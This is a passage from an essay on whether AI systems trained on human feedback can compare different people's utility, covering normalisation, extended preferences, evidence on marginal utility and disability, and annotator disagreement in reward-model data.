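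Even this version can't accommodate everything people mean by equality. The proof compares two coin tosses. If each pupil's share is ten hours, one toss gives ten hours to both pupils or to neither, while the other gives ten hours to only one of them. Someone who cares about equal outcomes could reasonably prefer the first toss. Aversion to risk can't explain this preference, because each pupil faces the same risk in both tosses. Harsanyi's third premise rules out this preference.

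The essay is right that giving up this premise has a drawback. Suppose the school changes the second toss to give a 49% chance that only Ada gets the hours, a 49% chance that only Ben does and a 2% chance that both do. Each pupil's chance rises to 51%, so both prefer it to tossing for them together. A planner who cares enough about equality will overrule them. The planner can reply that the pupils agree only because they don't yet know who will lose, and that there is a 98% chance that one of them will get all the hours and the other none. Some philosophers therefore accept unanimity when the outcome is certain but reject it for gambles.

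A comment below the essay raises a separate problem about fairness. One agent wants most of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants staples, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off in expectation can't choose either outcome for certain, because that would reduce the other agent's chance to zero. It can toss a coin, which gives each agent a 50% chance. It must therefore prefer the coin toss to both outcomes, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions forbid. Anyone who finds the coin toss fairer has a reason to reject the second premise.

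### Normalisation

Developers may hope to avoid these judgements by normalising, which means rescaling each person's utilities by a fixed rule before adding them. A common rule assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Economists call adding these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism.

In Sen's example, Ada's utility runs from 0 to 5 as her share rises from 0 to 100, and Ben's runs from 0 to 10. Dividing her numbers by 5 and his by 10 gives both pupils the function √x/10, and the best split becomes 50/50. Ada's share rises from 20 units to 50, but the rescaling has removed her disadvantage from the data. She still gets half as much utility from her 50 units as Ben gets from his, and the planner can no longer see this. The split would be the same if she got a thousandth as much as Ben or a thousand times as much.

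Other recipes have the same effect. A common one rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Ada's function is exactly half of Ben's, so the two differ only in their unit, and any recipe that removes differences in unit makes them identical.

Normalisation also makes trivial preferences count as much as desperate ones. Suppose a system has to choose one format for instructions on taking a medicine. Ada slightly prefers the typeface in the first version, while Ben can read only the second and will be in danger without it. With two options, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the totals tie. A narrow range of utilities can mean that someone gains little because of a disability, as in Sen's example, or that they hardly care. Normalisation increases the person's influence in either case, because the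 range alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The results can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ada and Ben disagree about whether a short or a long answer is better, and the developer adds an insulting answer that both dislike but Ada detests.

| Answer | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Sum after scaling the first two answers | Sum after scaling all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
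| Short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Insulting | −9 | −1 | – | 0 |

The insulting answer widens Ada's range so much that the difference between the short and long answers shrinks to 0.1 for her, while it stays at 0.5 for Ben. The long answer now wins instead of tying, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Language models can produce practically unlimited answers, so a developer has no obvious list to search for each person's best and worst.

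Different recipes can also give different results. Suppose Ada loves one of ten answers and is indifferent between the other nine, while Ben likes five of them and is indifferent between the other five. If we scale by range, the answer Ada loves counts as much as each answer Ben likes. If we equalise variances, it counts 1.67 times as much, because Ada's utilities are less spread out relative to their range. We can't tell from the pupils' choices which recipe is right.

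Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe the resulting dilemma for a planner who thinks that intensity of preference matters. The planner can't infer intensity from people's choices, and if it imposes a scale, such as −1 to 1, it can't meaningfully claim to be maximising average utility. They propose averaging people's choices instead. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other choose option a, so society should choose a with probability 0.6. This avoids comparing intensities, but the probability would still be 0.6 if one group had a mild preference and the other had its livelihood at stake.

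Theoretical work on alignment often builds in a scale too. Halpern and colleagues review theorems about distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total that a rule achieves from limited information. Researchers prove these theorems by assuming that every annotator's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1. This caps every annotator's possible gain at the same amount, however much is at stake for them. A developer can use the results to work out how much total utility a method might lose if that assumption is right, but not to justify the assumption.

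Ratings can express intensity, so they seem to offer more information than choices. But as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, giving everyone the same scale doesn't make them use it in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores between 0 and 10 while another stays between 90 and 100. If they rate different systems, the averages will reflect who did the rating. Even if two annotators rate every answer, one who uses the whole scale has about ten times as much influence on the average as one who stays between 45 and 55.

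The usual remedy is z-scoring, which subtracts each annotator's average from their ratings and divides the results by their standard deviation. Suppose one annotator rates three answers 40, 50 and 60, and another rates them 0, 50 and 100. Both get z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This is an improvement if the second annotator simply likes using extreme numbers, but if they really care five times as much, z-scoring discards information the developer wanted. It also can't correct for uneven steps, such as when an annotator sees a larger difference between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale than between 2 and 3.

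Building on earlier work by Craig Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give conditions under which averaging works. All annotators must agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and on how much utility each of the two has. They think machine translation might qualify, because a developer can show everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. Storytelling doesn't, because a story can be excellent in too many ways. But even in translation, people who agree on the best and worst outcomes may not assign them the same utilities. A tourist and a patient may agree on which translation of a medical form is correct, although only the patient will suffer if the form is mistranslated.

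They also tested ratings against an alternative, using stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. From earlier research, they expected annotators to have five particular preferences, such as favouring each model over the next smallest. Average ratings on a five-point scale recovered two of the five. When annotators instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to another, the averages recovered all five. Probabilities have fixed endpoints that mean the same for everyone, so they are a better way to measure which system people tend to prefer. They still don't compare people's gains, because someone who barely cares about stories and someone who loves them can both answer 80%. A developer would need information besides their ratings to tell those two people apart.

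## A common function that lists personal differences as inputs

The best defence of a shared utility function starts from the idea that differences in preferences have causes. If one annotator loves stories and another barely cares about them, there is presumably some explanation, such as how their parents brought them up. We can include those causes as inputs to the function.

Harsanyi's extended utility function does this. Harsanyi writes person i's utility as

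Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ).

Aᵢ stands for the person's circumstances and Rᵢ for their psychological characteristics. V represents the psychological laws that connect these with utility. V has no subscript because Harsanyi assumes that R explains every difference between people's utility functions.

This claim is hard to refute. If two people had the same circumstances and recorded characteristics but got different utility, Harsanyi could reply that the record had left something out. He expected errors in our estimates of V, especially for people from a very different culture or social background, but he denied that such errors make comparisons meaningless.

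The economist Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same kind of function by broadening the definition of a good. In *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), a Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, he counts everything that affects a person's satisfaction as a good, including both wine and the ability to appreciate it. He argues that if the list of goods is complete, everyone should have the same utility function for what they receive. Nobody can transfer a discerning palate to somebody else, which limits what a planner can do. But Arrow thinks people can still prefer to have one, just as a sick person can prefer to be well even if there is no cure.

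Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, quotes a version of this idea that Serge-Christophe Kolm published in 1972. If two people's preferences appear to differ, Kolm wrote, "there is something which makes them different from each other". He proposed moving this factor into the object of their preferences, and claimed that once we have moved every such factor, their preferences must be identical.

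### The causal argument

Kolm's version should appeal to AI developers because it is meant to derive comparisons between people from preferences, which feedback expresses. It relies on extended preferences. As Adler explains in *Harsanyi 2.0* (2011), these are preferences for having one person's attributes in one outcome rather than another person's attributes in another. For example, Ada might prefer being herself with two hours of tutoring to being Ben with four. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them to rank Ada's situation against Ben's.

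Broome reconstructs the argument that everyone does. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Each person's preferences have causes.
2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences, so a single function with the causes as inputs can represent everyone's preferences.
3. Extended preferences have causes too, so a single function can also represent everyone's extended preferences.
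4. A single function that represents everyone's extended preferences represents extended preferences that everyone shares.
5. We can therefore use these shared preferences to compare how well off different people are.

Broome's objection is to step 4, and he explains it with a simple example. Suppose somebody's preferences between comfort and excitement depend on their age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age in years, this function represents the preferences:

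F(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort matters more as the person gets older. But we could equally well use

G(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which is F multiplied by 100/t. The table applies both functions to a comfortable life, with 8 units of comfort and 4 of excitement, and to an exciting life with the amounts reversed. It uses logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers simple.

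| Life | F at age 25 | F at age 75 | G at age 25 | G at age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 2.25 | 2.75 | 9.00 | 3.67 |
| Exciting | 2.75 | 2.25 | 11.00 | 3.00 |

Under both functions, the person prefers the exciting life at 25 and the comfortable one at 75. But for someone living the comfortable life, ageing from 25 to 75 raises F and lowers G. We can't tell which function is right from the person's choices between comfort and excitement, or from their choices between gambles, because at any given age G is F in a different unit. Both functions fit these choices whether the person loves or hates getting older.

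Broome argues that comfort and excitement are objects of the person's preferences in this example, while age only causes those preferences. The semicolon in F separates the objects from the cause. The person prefers any change in comfort that raises F, but a change in age may raise F only because of how we happened to write the function. We can transform any such function differently for each set of causes, as long as we preserve the ranking within each set. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old both live the comfortable life, a planner who used F would conclude that the 75-year-old was better off, while one who used G would conclude the opposite.

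A defender of the argument could reply that people care about their age, so age can be an object of preference as well as a cause of it. Broome agrees that one characteristic can have both roles, but points out that it usually takes a different value in each. The causes of a preference are the characteristics a person actually has, and the objects are the characteristics the person is thinking about having.

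In a variant of the example, comfort is addictive, so how much somebody wants it depends on how much they already have instead of on their age. Someone with 60 units of comfort prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, while someone with 40 units of comfort has the opposite preference. We might try to get a single ranking by assuming that people always have the amount of comfort they are considering, but the result again depends on the choice of function. With F, the two combinations tie at 5.67, while with G, the one with less comfort wins by 14.18 to 9.45.

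### Academics and financial advisers

Broome also gives a direct counterexample. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now if he were a financial adviser, but the value he puts on it now affects how he ranks the two lives. A financial adviser who values an opulent lifestyle would presumably rank them the other way. Kolm seems to have thought that we stop being subject to a cause of our preferences when we contemplate it, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

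He finds another argument mixed in with the causal one in Harsanyi's and Arrow's work. If Ada took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain. Ben's life would therefore be exactly as good for her as it is for Ben, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines being him. So if people prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

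Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. His own preference can hardly make it true that an academic is better off than a financial adviser. At most, rational and well-informed people prefer the better life. But he and the adviser could both be rational and well informed and still prefer different lives, because they may give different weights to knowledge and luxury. He doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better.

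Broome nevertheless has no doubt that we can compare many people's wellbeing. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he therefore concludes that the argument's failure refutes the view that preferences are our only source of information about wellbeing.

His objection leaves open one reading of V, as a measure of felt satisfaction, which Harsanyi sometimes seems to have meant by "utility". If satisfaction comes in definite amounts, there could well be a law that predicts it from people's circumstances and characteristics, and that law could be the same for everyone. But the common scale would then come from whatever makes one person's satisfaction comparable with another's, not from listing the causes of people's preferences.

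### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, ask whether extended preferences could support comparisons even if those preferences differ from person to person. They first answer the objection that preferring to be somebody else makes no sense. Just as a person can prefer to be cured while knowing that they will stay ill, Ada can prefer being Ben while knowing that she is Ada. But this preference can't show up directly in her choices, because she can never choose to become Ben.

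They agree with Broome that such preferences differ, and then look for a way to build comparisons that respects two requirements. If Ada prefers one option for herself, she should be better off with it. And if everyone would rather be one person in one situation than another person in another, the first person should be better off. These can conflict. Suppose Ada and Ben would each rather study maths than art, but everyone, including both of them, has these extended preferences:

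- They would rather be Ada studying art than Ben studying maths.
- They would rather be Ben studying art than Ada studying maths.

Ada is better off with maths than with art because she prefers it. Everyone agrees that Ada with art is better off than Ben with maths. Ben is also better off with maths than with art because he prefers it. But everyone agrees that Ben with art is better off than Ada with maths, so the ranking is circular.

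Harsanyi's "principle of acceptance" would prevent this. It requires anyone who imagines being Ben to rank Ben's options as Ben does. But Greaves and Lederman argue that reasonable people can violate it. In their adaptation of Broome's example, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga may think so little of a banker's preferences that, if she had to have them, she would rather live as an academic with them unsatisfied.

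They conclude that anyone who wants to base wellbeing on extended preferences has three bad options. The first is to let people like Olga break the principle, but then the theory will sometimes overrule what people prefer for themselves.

Another option is to require that rational, informed people never contradict the facts about who is better off, while letting them disagree when there is no such fact. Then whenever two of them have opposite preferences between two lives, neither life is better than the other, nor are they equally good. In a population the size of a country, somebody will probably think education is bad, and somebody else will think the same of health or pleasure, so there would be very few facts about who is better off.

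The remaining option is to count people as fully rational only if they all agree. But this is circular, because it says that one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and that people are rational because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by what a rational agent believes, and then defining a rational agent as one whose mathematical beliefs are true.

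The trilemma is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Someone who thinks well-being consists in happiness or health can avoid the trilemma, but would have to measure happiness or health instead. Greaves and Lederman suggest two other ways to avoid it while keeping the preference view. One is to compare the positions of options in people's rankings, which is a form of normalisation. The other is to accept as a basic fact that some people's desires are stronger than others'.

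Combining different people's extended preferences into one ranking is also difficult. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Lederman and Greaves (2017) present a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend looking for rules that violate Arrow's independence condition, so that the ranking of two lives can depend on more than how people rank those two.

### Adler's sympathetic spectators

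In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Adler tries to repair the programme by changing what an extended preference is. He finds two faults in Harsanyi's request that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions.

The request can be impossible to carry out. Adler imagines Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, comparing Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. If the time of Sue's birth is essential to who she is, she could not have been born in the first century BC and become queen of Egypt. People can also have extended preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with wellbeing. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer being a wrongdoer in prison to being one who escapes, even though the prisoner is worse off.

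Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning care for another person. To compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, Sue asks which she would want for Cleopatra if she cared only about Cleopatra. This method can't compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. In such cases, Adler asks Sue to judge which person is better off.

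Spectators may disagree, so Adler proposes a "Pooling Rule", under which one person is at least as well off as another exactly when every spectator thinks so. If one spectator thinks Ada is better off than Ben and another thinks the reverse, the rule leaves them unranked. As with Sen's rough comparisons, a planner may get too few rankings to make a decision. Adler acknowledges this and leaves the search for other rules to future research.

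Greaves and Lederman correctly object that a judgement about who is better off isn't a preference, so Adler has given up on deriving comparisons from preferences. Adler accepts that his account uses the idea of wellbeing to explain comparisons of wellbeing, but denies that this is viciously circular. He compares his account to defining red things as those that look red to normal observers. The change also helps in practice, because we can ask people who they think is better off. But Adler no longer has a single function that everyone shares. Each spectator has their own, and the planner can use only the comparisons they all agree on.

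Adler's spectators can also overrule people about their own lives. A sympathetic spectator might want good health for someone who would choose a more indulgent life. Adler offers an alternative in which each person's self-interested preferences determine what is better for that person, but people can still disagree about how that person's life compares with others' lives.

### Applying the function to Sen's example

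Suppose that, despite these objections, a planner had the correct V. In Sen's example, R would record that Ada is disabled and Ben isn't. In a passage that Adler quotes, Harsanyi instead counts a person's health among their circumstances, but this makes no difference here because V takes both R and circumstances as inputs.

Let r be ½ for Ada and 1 for Ben, and let V(x, r) = r√x, where x is income. This single function describes both of them, but at any given income Ada has half of Ben's utility and half his marginal utility. The utilitarian rule therefore still gives her the smaller share.

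The proof that everyone should get equal shares relied on everyone having the same function of income alone. With an extended function, the sum of utilities is highest where the marginal utilities V′(a, R_Ada) and V′(b, R_Ben) are equal, with V′ meaning the slope of V as income rises. An even split meets this condition for every total income only if the two slopes are the same at every income. In that case, we can write

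V(x, R) = g(x) + h(R),

so a person's characteristics can only add or subtract a fixed amount of utility. A constant pain that money can't relieve fits this form. A disability that changes how much good income does someone doesn't. Everyone could therefore share V even if the utilitarian rule gave disabled people less income than others, or more. A common V makes it possible to compare people, but equal shares require a further claim about how R affects marginal utility.

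The same is true of Arrow's list of goods. A planner who knows that everyone has the same function still doesn't know whether someone who lacks a nontransferable good would gain more or less from extra income than others would.

A planner must also be careful about what R leaves out. Adler, objecting to a related proposal, imagines a mild health impairment that people would rather not have but that doesn't change how they rank anything. If R listed only the causes of people's preferences, it would omit the impairment, even though people are worse off with it. Ada's disability could be like this, since ½√x and √x rank incomes the same way.

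### What a system would need to learn

An AI system that tried to learn V from people's choices would face the problem in Broome's example. Suppose the system knows each pupil's r and sees every choice they make between shares of income, and between gambles on those shares. All three functions in this table fit the data perfectly, because they differ only in each pupil's unit of utility.

| Function | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Utilitarian split (Ada, Ben) |
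|---|---|---|---|
| r√x | ½√a | √b | 20/80 |
| √x | √a | √b | 50/50 |
| √x / r | 2√a | √b | 80/20 |

A system designed to favour simple explanations might choose √x, which omits r. It would then treat Ada as no worse off than Ben, without any evidence for this.

Choices that could change a pupil's characteristics would be more informative. Arrow points out that if an illness had a cure, we could test someone's preference for being well by asking whether they would pay for the cure. If r√x is correct and Ada prefers what makes her better off, she would give up as much as three quarters of her income for a complete cure, because √(x/4) equals ½√x. If √x were correct, she would pay nothing.

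But Ada's answer compares her life with the disability to her life without it. To compare her with Ben, the system must assume that if she were cured, she would get the same utility as he does. To use her answer for other disabled people, it must assume that they would make the same trade, and people with different values might not. Many characteristics, such as a person's childhood, also can't be tested this way because money can't change them.

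Pupils' ratings of their own lives could also distort the system's estimates. Suppose Ada and Ben were equally well off at equal incomes, but Ada gave ratings half as high as his because she used the scale more cautiously. The system would estimate her r as ½ and give her 20 units out of 100.

Adler suggests asking other people who is better off, which would avoid relying on Ada's use of the scale. Arrow saw a difficulty with such judgements. If someone's satisfaction depends on an inner quality that the judge lacks, the judge has never had the experience needed to assess it. Judges will then give different answers, but a common function requires them all to give the same one. Arrow was also uneasy about reducing people to lists of qualities, which he thought denied their individuality.

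Finally, the system would need a nearly complete record of the characteristics that matter. Suppose it could measure wellbeing perfectly but had no record of disability, and half the pupils had an r of ½ while the rest had an r of 1. The best single curve it could fit would be the average of the two groups' curves, ¾√x. It would give Ada and Ben equal shares, just as Lerner's planner did when it didn't know who had which function. If two people's records are the same, an extended function predicts that they get the same utility from the same resources, which is what the simpler assumption predicts for everyone.

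## Evidence on how much people's utility functions differ

Omitting a characteristic from the system's records does little harm if the characteristic hardly changes how much people benefit from their resources, but a lot of harm if it halves that benefit. It is partly an empirical question which case is typical, and economists have studied it for decades, mostly to inform tax and insurance policy.

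### How fast marginal utility falls with income

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, tried to measure ρ, the number that sets how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises. They used six surveys that asked people how happy or satisfied they were. Together these contain about 212,000 responses from people aged 30 to 55, in more than 50 countries, between 1972 and 2005. For a person with income y, they fitted

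reported happiness = α × (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ) + other influences + error,

where the other influences include age, education, marital status, work and country. When ρ is 1, the fraction becomes log y. The number α sets how large the effect of income is, and ρ sets the shape of the curve.

| Survey | Estimate of ρ (95% interval) | Happiness points that go with 10% more income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.20 (0.91–1.48) | 0.07 |
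| Germany | 1.26 (0.90–1.63) | 0.05 |
| Britain | 1.30 (0.97–1.62) | 0.03 |
| European Social Survey | 1.34 (1.12–1.55) | 0.05 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 1.19 (0.87–1.52) | 0.08 |
| World Values Survey | 1.25 (1.05–1.45) | 0.06 |

The last column is for someone with the average income for their country, with all answers rescaled to 0–10. The single value of ρ that best fits the six surveys is 1.26 (interval 1.16 to 1.37). At that value, an extra pound adds about 18 times as much utility for someone with a tenth of the income. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, it would add ten times as much.

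The value of ρ matters to anyone building an allocation system. Under Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' curve for Ethiopian households, $100 is worth seven and a half times as much at an income of $1,000 as at $2,000. With a ρ of 1.26, the ratio would be 2.3.

The estimates are also similar across groups of people. They run from 1.13 for the least educated third to 1.44 for people who have never married, and every group's interval includes 1.26. But some of these intervals are wide (0.85 to 1.40 for the least educated), so the groups could still differ moderately. Layard and colleagues report that estimates from choices under risk vary much more, from close to 0 for game-show contestants to above 10 for buyers of insurance. They think such choices are a poor guide to how people feel later, which is a reason to prefer the happiness surveys if utility means wellbeing. A developer who inferred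 ρ from users' gambles could end up with a very different curve from one who used the surveys.

A weakness of the happiness surveys is that they rely on everyone using the happiness scale in the same way, apart from random error. Layard and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people's ratings correlate with their friends' ratings of them, and with activity in the parts of the brain that register good and bad feelings. These correlations show that the ratings carry information about who is happier, but not that going from 6 to 7 is as big a step for one person as for another.

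They did check one way the scale could mislead. If people squeeze their answers together near the top, happiness will seem to level off faster than it does. In the German data, happier people's answers did fluctuate less, as we would expect if people were squeezing them. Correcting for this lowered ρ only from 1.26 to 1.24, although the correction assumes that true happiness fluctuates equally at every level.

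Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Danes report more happiness than Poles with similar incomes, either because life in Denmark is better or because Danes give more generous ratings. The model includes a separate term for each country, which keeps either difference from biasing the estimate of ρ but doesn't show whether Danes are better off.

The model also gives everyone in a country the same α in a given year, which is the main limit on applying it to Ada and Ben. In Sen's example, their utility curves have the same shape, so a survey of people like them could recover that shape perfectly without showing that Ben gets twice as much utility as Ada from any income. Layard and colleagues also acknowledge that ρ could vary between individuals in ways unrelated to sex, age, education or marital status.

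### Marginal utility in illness and disability

The happiness surveys leave out how much a given amount of money does for a person, which is what matters for disabled people. Researchers could measure this by how much insurance people buy against losing income through illness, since people who expect money to do more for them when ill should buy more. But sickness insurance is usually compulsory (Kanninen and Bockerman, 2026), so there are few choices to observe. Researchers have relied instead on reported happiness and on hypothetical questions.

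Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, tracked older Americans' happiness over several years as they developed chronic diseases. Suppose a richer person's happiness falls from 8 to 6 with an illness, and a poorer person's falls from 6 to 5. The richer person was two points happier when both were healthy but is only one point happier when both are ill, so the extra money seems to add half as much happiness during illness. The measured effect was smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a 10% to 25% fall in marginal utility.

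Following the same people avoids level comparisons between them but still requires unit comparisons. If the poorer person takes a point off every rating, their happiness falls from 5 to 4 instead of from 6 to 5, which is still a fall of one point. So nobody has to judge whether the richer person's 8 is really better than the poorer person's 6. But the method still compares the sizes of their falls. If the same change in feeling moves richer people's ratings by two points and poorer people's by one, illness might have hurt both people equally.

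Viscusi and Evans (1990), in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, used a survey of 249 workers in the chemical industry. The workers first estimated their yearly risk of injury, which averaged 8%. They then read a warning label for a chemical that would replace the one they worked with, and estimated the risk again. It now averaged 25%. Finally, they named the pay rise that would make them accept the change, and the average was 17%. If U is a worker's utility function when healthy and V is the same worker's function after an injury, the answers should satisfy

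(1 − p₁) × U(old pay) + p₁ × V(old compensation) = (1 − p₂) × U(new pay) + p₂ × V(new compensation),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and compensation is the roughly two thirds of pay that an injured worker receives.

One equation per worker isn't enough to find a worker's utility functions for both good health and injury, so Viscusi and Evans assumed the workers were largely alike and fitted the same parameters to all 249. On average, marginal utility after an injury was 0.77 of its healthy level at the same income. The standard error was 0.13, so this is moderate evidence that marginal utility falls, but poor evidence of how much. When they let the effect vary with education and years in the job, the average became 0.86, which they could not distinguish from no change.

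They also fitted a logarithmic model, which gave 0.93. This adds less support than it seems to, because the model uses a single multiplier for both total and marginal utility. The model therefore assumes that anyone who would rather be healthy also gets less utility from an extra dollar when injured.

The estimate for workers who read a label for an eye irritant depended heavily on the model. The more flexible model put their marginal utility after an injury at 2.5 times the healthy level, and the logarithmic one put it at 0.96 times. The first figure is very imprecise, and the model fitted this group badly, but a rise in marginal utility is plausible because watering eyes don't stop people from enjoying what they buy. *Estimation of State-Dependent Utility Functions Using Survey Data* (Viscusi and Evans, 1991) used a later survey about minor health effects and found that people treated all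 but one of the temporary conditions like a loss of income, which raises marginal utility.

In *Disability and Marginal Utility of Income*, Tengstam (2007) studied a severe and permanent disability and found the opposite of Viscusi and Evans's main result. Participants chose between imagined lotteries that would determine both their income and whether they had been paralysed in both legs from birth. Suppose someone has an equal chance of each life, with the same income in both. If they would give up as much as £150 in the life without paralysis to have £100 more in the life with it, an extra pound is worth about one and a half times as much to them in the life with paralysis. Most participants had a higher marginal utility of income in the life with paralysis, and the median ratio of that marginal utility to the one without paralysis was between 1.16 and 1.92.

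These choices may reflect more than what participants expected to get from the money. Supporters of four Swedish parties (Left, Social Democratic, Green and Liberal) tended to have higher ratios, and some may have been choosing what they thought was fair for disabled people. The gambles of Sen's imaginary speaker had the same problem. But people with personal experience of mobility impairment also had higher ratios, and they presumably know more about what the money would be for.

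Suppose that Ada and Ben divide 100 units and that both have utility curves with a ρ of 1.26, but at any given income Ada's marginal utility is m times Ben's. The utilitarian rule then gives Ada m^(1/1.26) times Ben's share.

| Source of the multiple | m | Ada's utilitarian share |
|---|---|---|
| Sen's example | 0.50 | 37 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues, chronic disease | 0.75–0.90 | 44–48 |
| Viscusi and Evans, job injury | 0.77 | 45 |
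| Tengstam, paralysis from birth | 1.16–1.92 | 53–63 |

Even the lower estimates give Ada much closer to an equal share than the 20 units she got with square-root functions. But the table shouldn't guide policy. Brown and colleagues (2016), who also asked about hypothetical disabilities, warned against using their own findings to set precise values. The studies also compare people's marginal utility in one state of health with their own in another, so the table still depends on the earlier assumption that a cured Ada would get as much from her income as Ben.

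The results could differ in sign for several reasons, not all of which imply a mistake. A health problem can lower the marginal utility of money by preventing someone from using things it buys, such as foreign travel, or raise it by creating new costs, such as Ada's medicine. Which effect is larger may well depend on the condition and on who pays, since needs covered by an insurer or the state don't make the person's own money more valuable. Reported happiness and choices between gambles also measure different things, as the range of estimates of ρ suggests.

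I don't expect better studies to find a single number for the effect of disability on marginal utility. Sen's case, in which a disabled person is worse off and also gains less from extra resources, looks realistic for some conditions. For paralysis it may be the exception. If so, a utilitarian planner would usually give the disabled person more.

### Disagreement about AI outputs

The data on AI outputs record how people rank them. The 2024 PRISM study collected 27,172 comparisons, but only one person annotated each prompt, so it never recorded two people judging the same set of answers.

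*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts out of a set of 60 and chose the best of four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

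Each participant's score on a contrast was the average of their choices, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. In all five countries these averages clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A separate model for each country would therefore miss a lot of disagreement between people in the same country. By comparison, almost all of the 21 language models tested in English scored as secular and favouring self-expression, and the range of their scores covered only 41% of the American participants' scores.

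The spread of the averages doesn't show how much of this disagreement is systematic, because each average rests on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts would have concerned one of the two contrasts, or seven per contrast if they were evenly divided. If everyone had identical preferences and picked each of the three answers a third of the time, a quarter of participants would by chance have averages below 0.3 or above 0.7 after seven prompts.

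The share of variance that comes from noise depends on how many of each person's choices we average, so there is no single percentage to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's long-run averages have a variance of 0.02, and that one person's choices vary around their own average with a variance of 0.15. Lasting differences between people then account for 12% of the variance in single choices, 48% in averages of seven, and 90% in averages of 67. A developer who looked at only one choice per person would therefore see mostly noise, even though averages of 67 would show mostly real disagreement in the same population.

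Zhang and colleagues' second contribution, a dataset called Community Alignment, makes this kind of analysis more feasible. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, with a median of 67 per annotator, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can check whether an annotator's choices on half of the prompts predict that annotator's choices on the other half, which they wouldn't if all disagreement were noise. But choices that vary from prompt to prompt aren't necessarily noise, since someone may want a religious answer about bereavement and a secular one about travel. To isolate the noise, researchers would have to ask the same person the same question more than once.

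Disagreement also depends on which answers people see. When a model produced four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If all four answers to a grieving user are secular, a religious annotator cannot register a preference for something else, so datasets built in the usual way probably understate how much people differ. The survey has the opposite bias, because the researchers chose answers that would divide people.

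### Which claims the evidence bears on

The survey of AI outputs tests only the first of the four meanings of a shared utility function, that everyone ranks outputs alike. Even without an estimate of the noise, the results make that claim hard to believe for prompts that involve values. They provide no evidence on whether people get the same benefit from money or tutoring.

The income surveys bear on only part of the second meaning, that everyone gets the same utility from the same holdings. They support a similar average utility curve in different populations, with marginal utility falling a little faster than Bernoulli thought. The health studies count against the rest of that claim, because they suggest that two people who start with the same curve can get different utility from the same holdings once one of them falls ill. These studies also give a first, rough idea of one input to the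 extended function, the third meaning.

Nobody in this literature has tested the fourth meaning, that a unit of one person's utility is as large as a unit of another's. Layard and colleagues assume it when they pool happiness ratings, and Finkelstein and colleagues need it to compare the falls of rich and poor people. So it is quite possible that marginal utility diminishes at a similar rate for nearly everyone, while some people get several times as much utility as others from the same income.

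## What a single reward model assumes about the people who trained it

A standard reward model cannot represent such differences between people, because its training data don't show who made which choice. Each example contains a prompt, the answer an annotator chose and the one they rejected. If Ada and Ben swapped all their choices, the developer would have the same dataset and train the same model.

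A Bradley–Terry fit treats disagreement between annotators as error. But as Micha (2025) points out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, people can also disagree because they have different values or priorities. Even then, the fit produces a score for every answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that when each type of person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with different scores, no single set of scores can in general reproduce the choices of the whole group. The fit returns the scores that come closest, which resolves the disagreement by a rule the developer may not know about.

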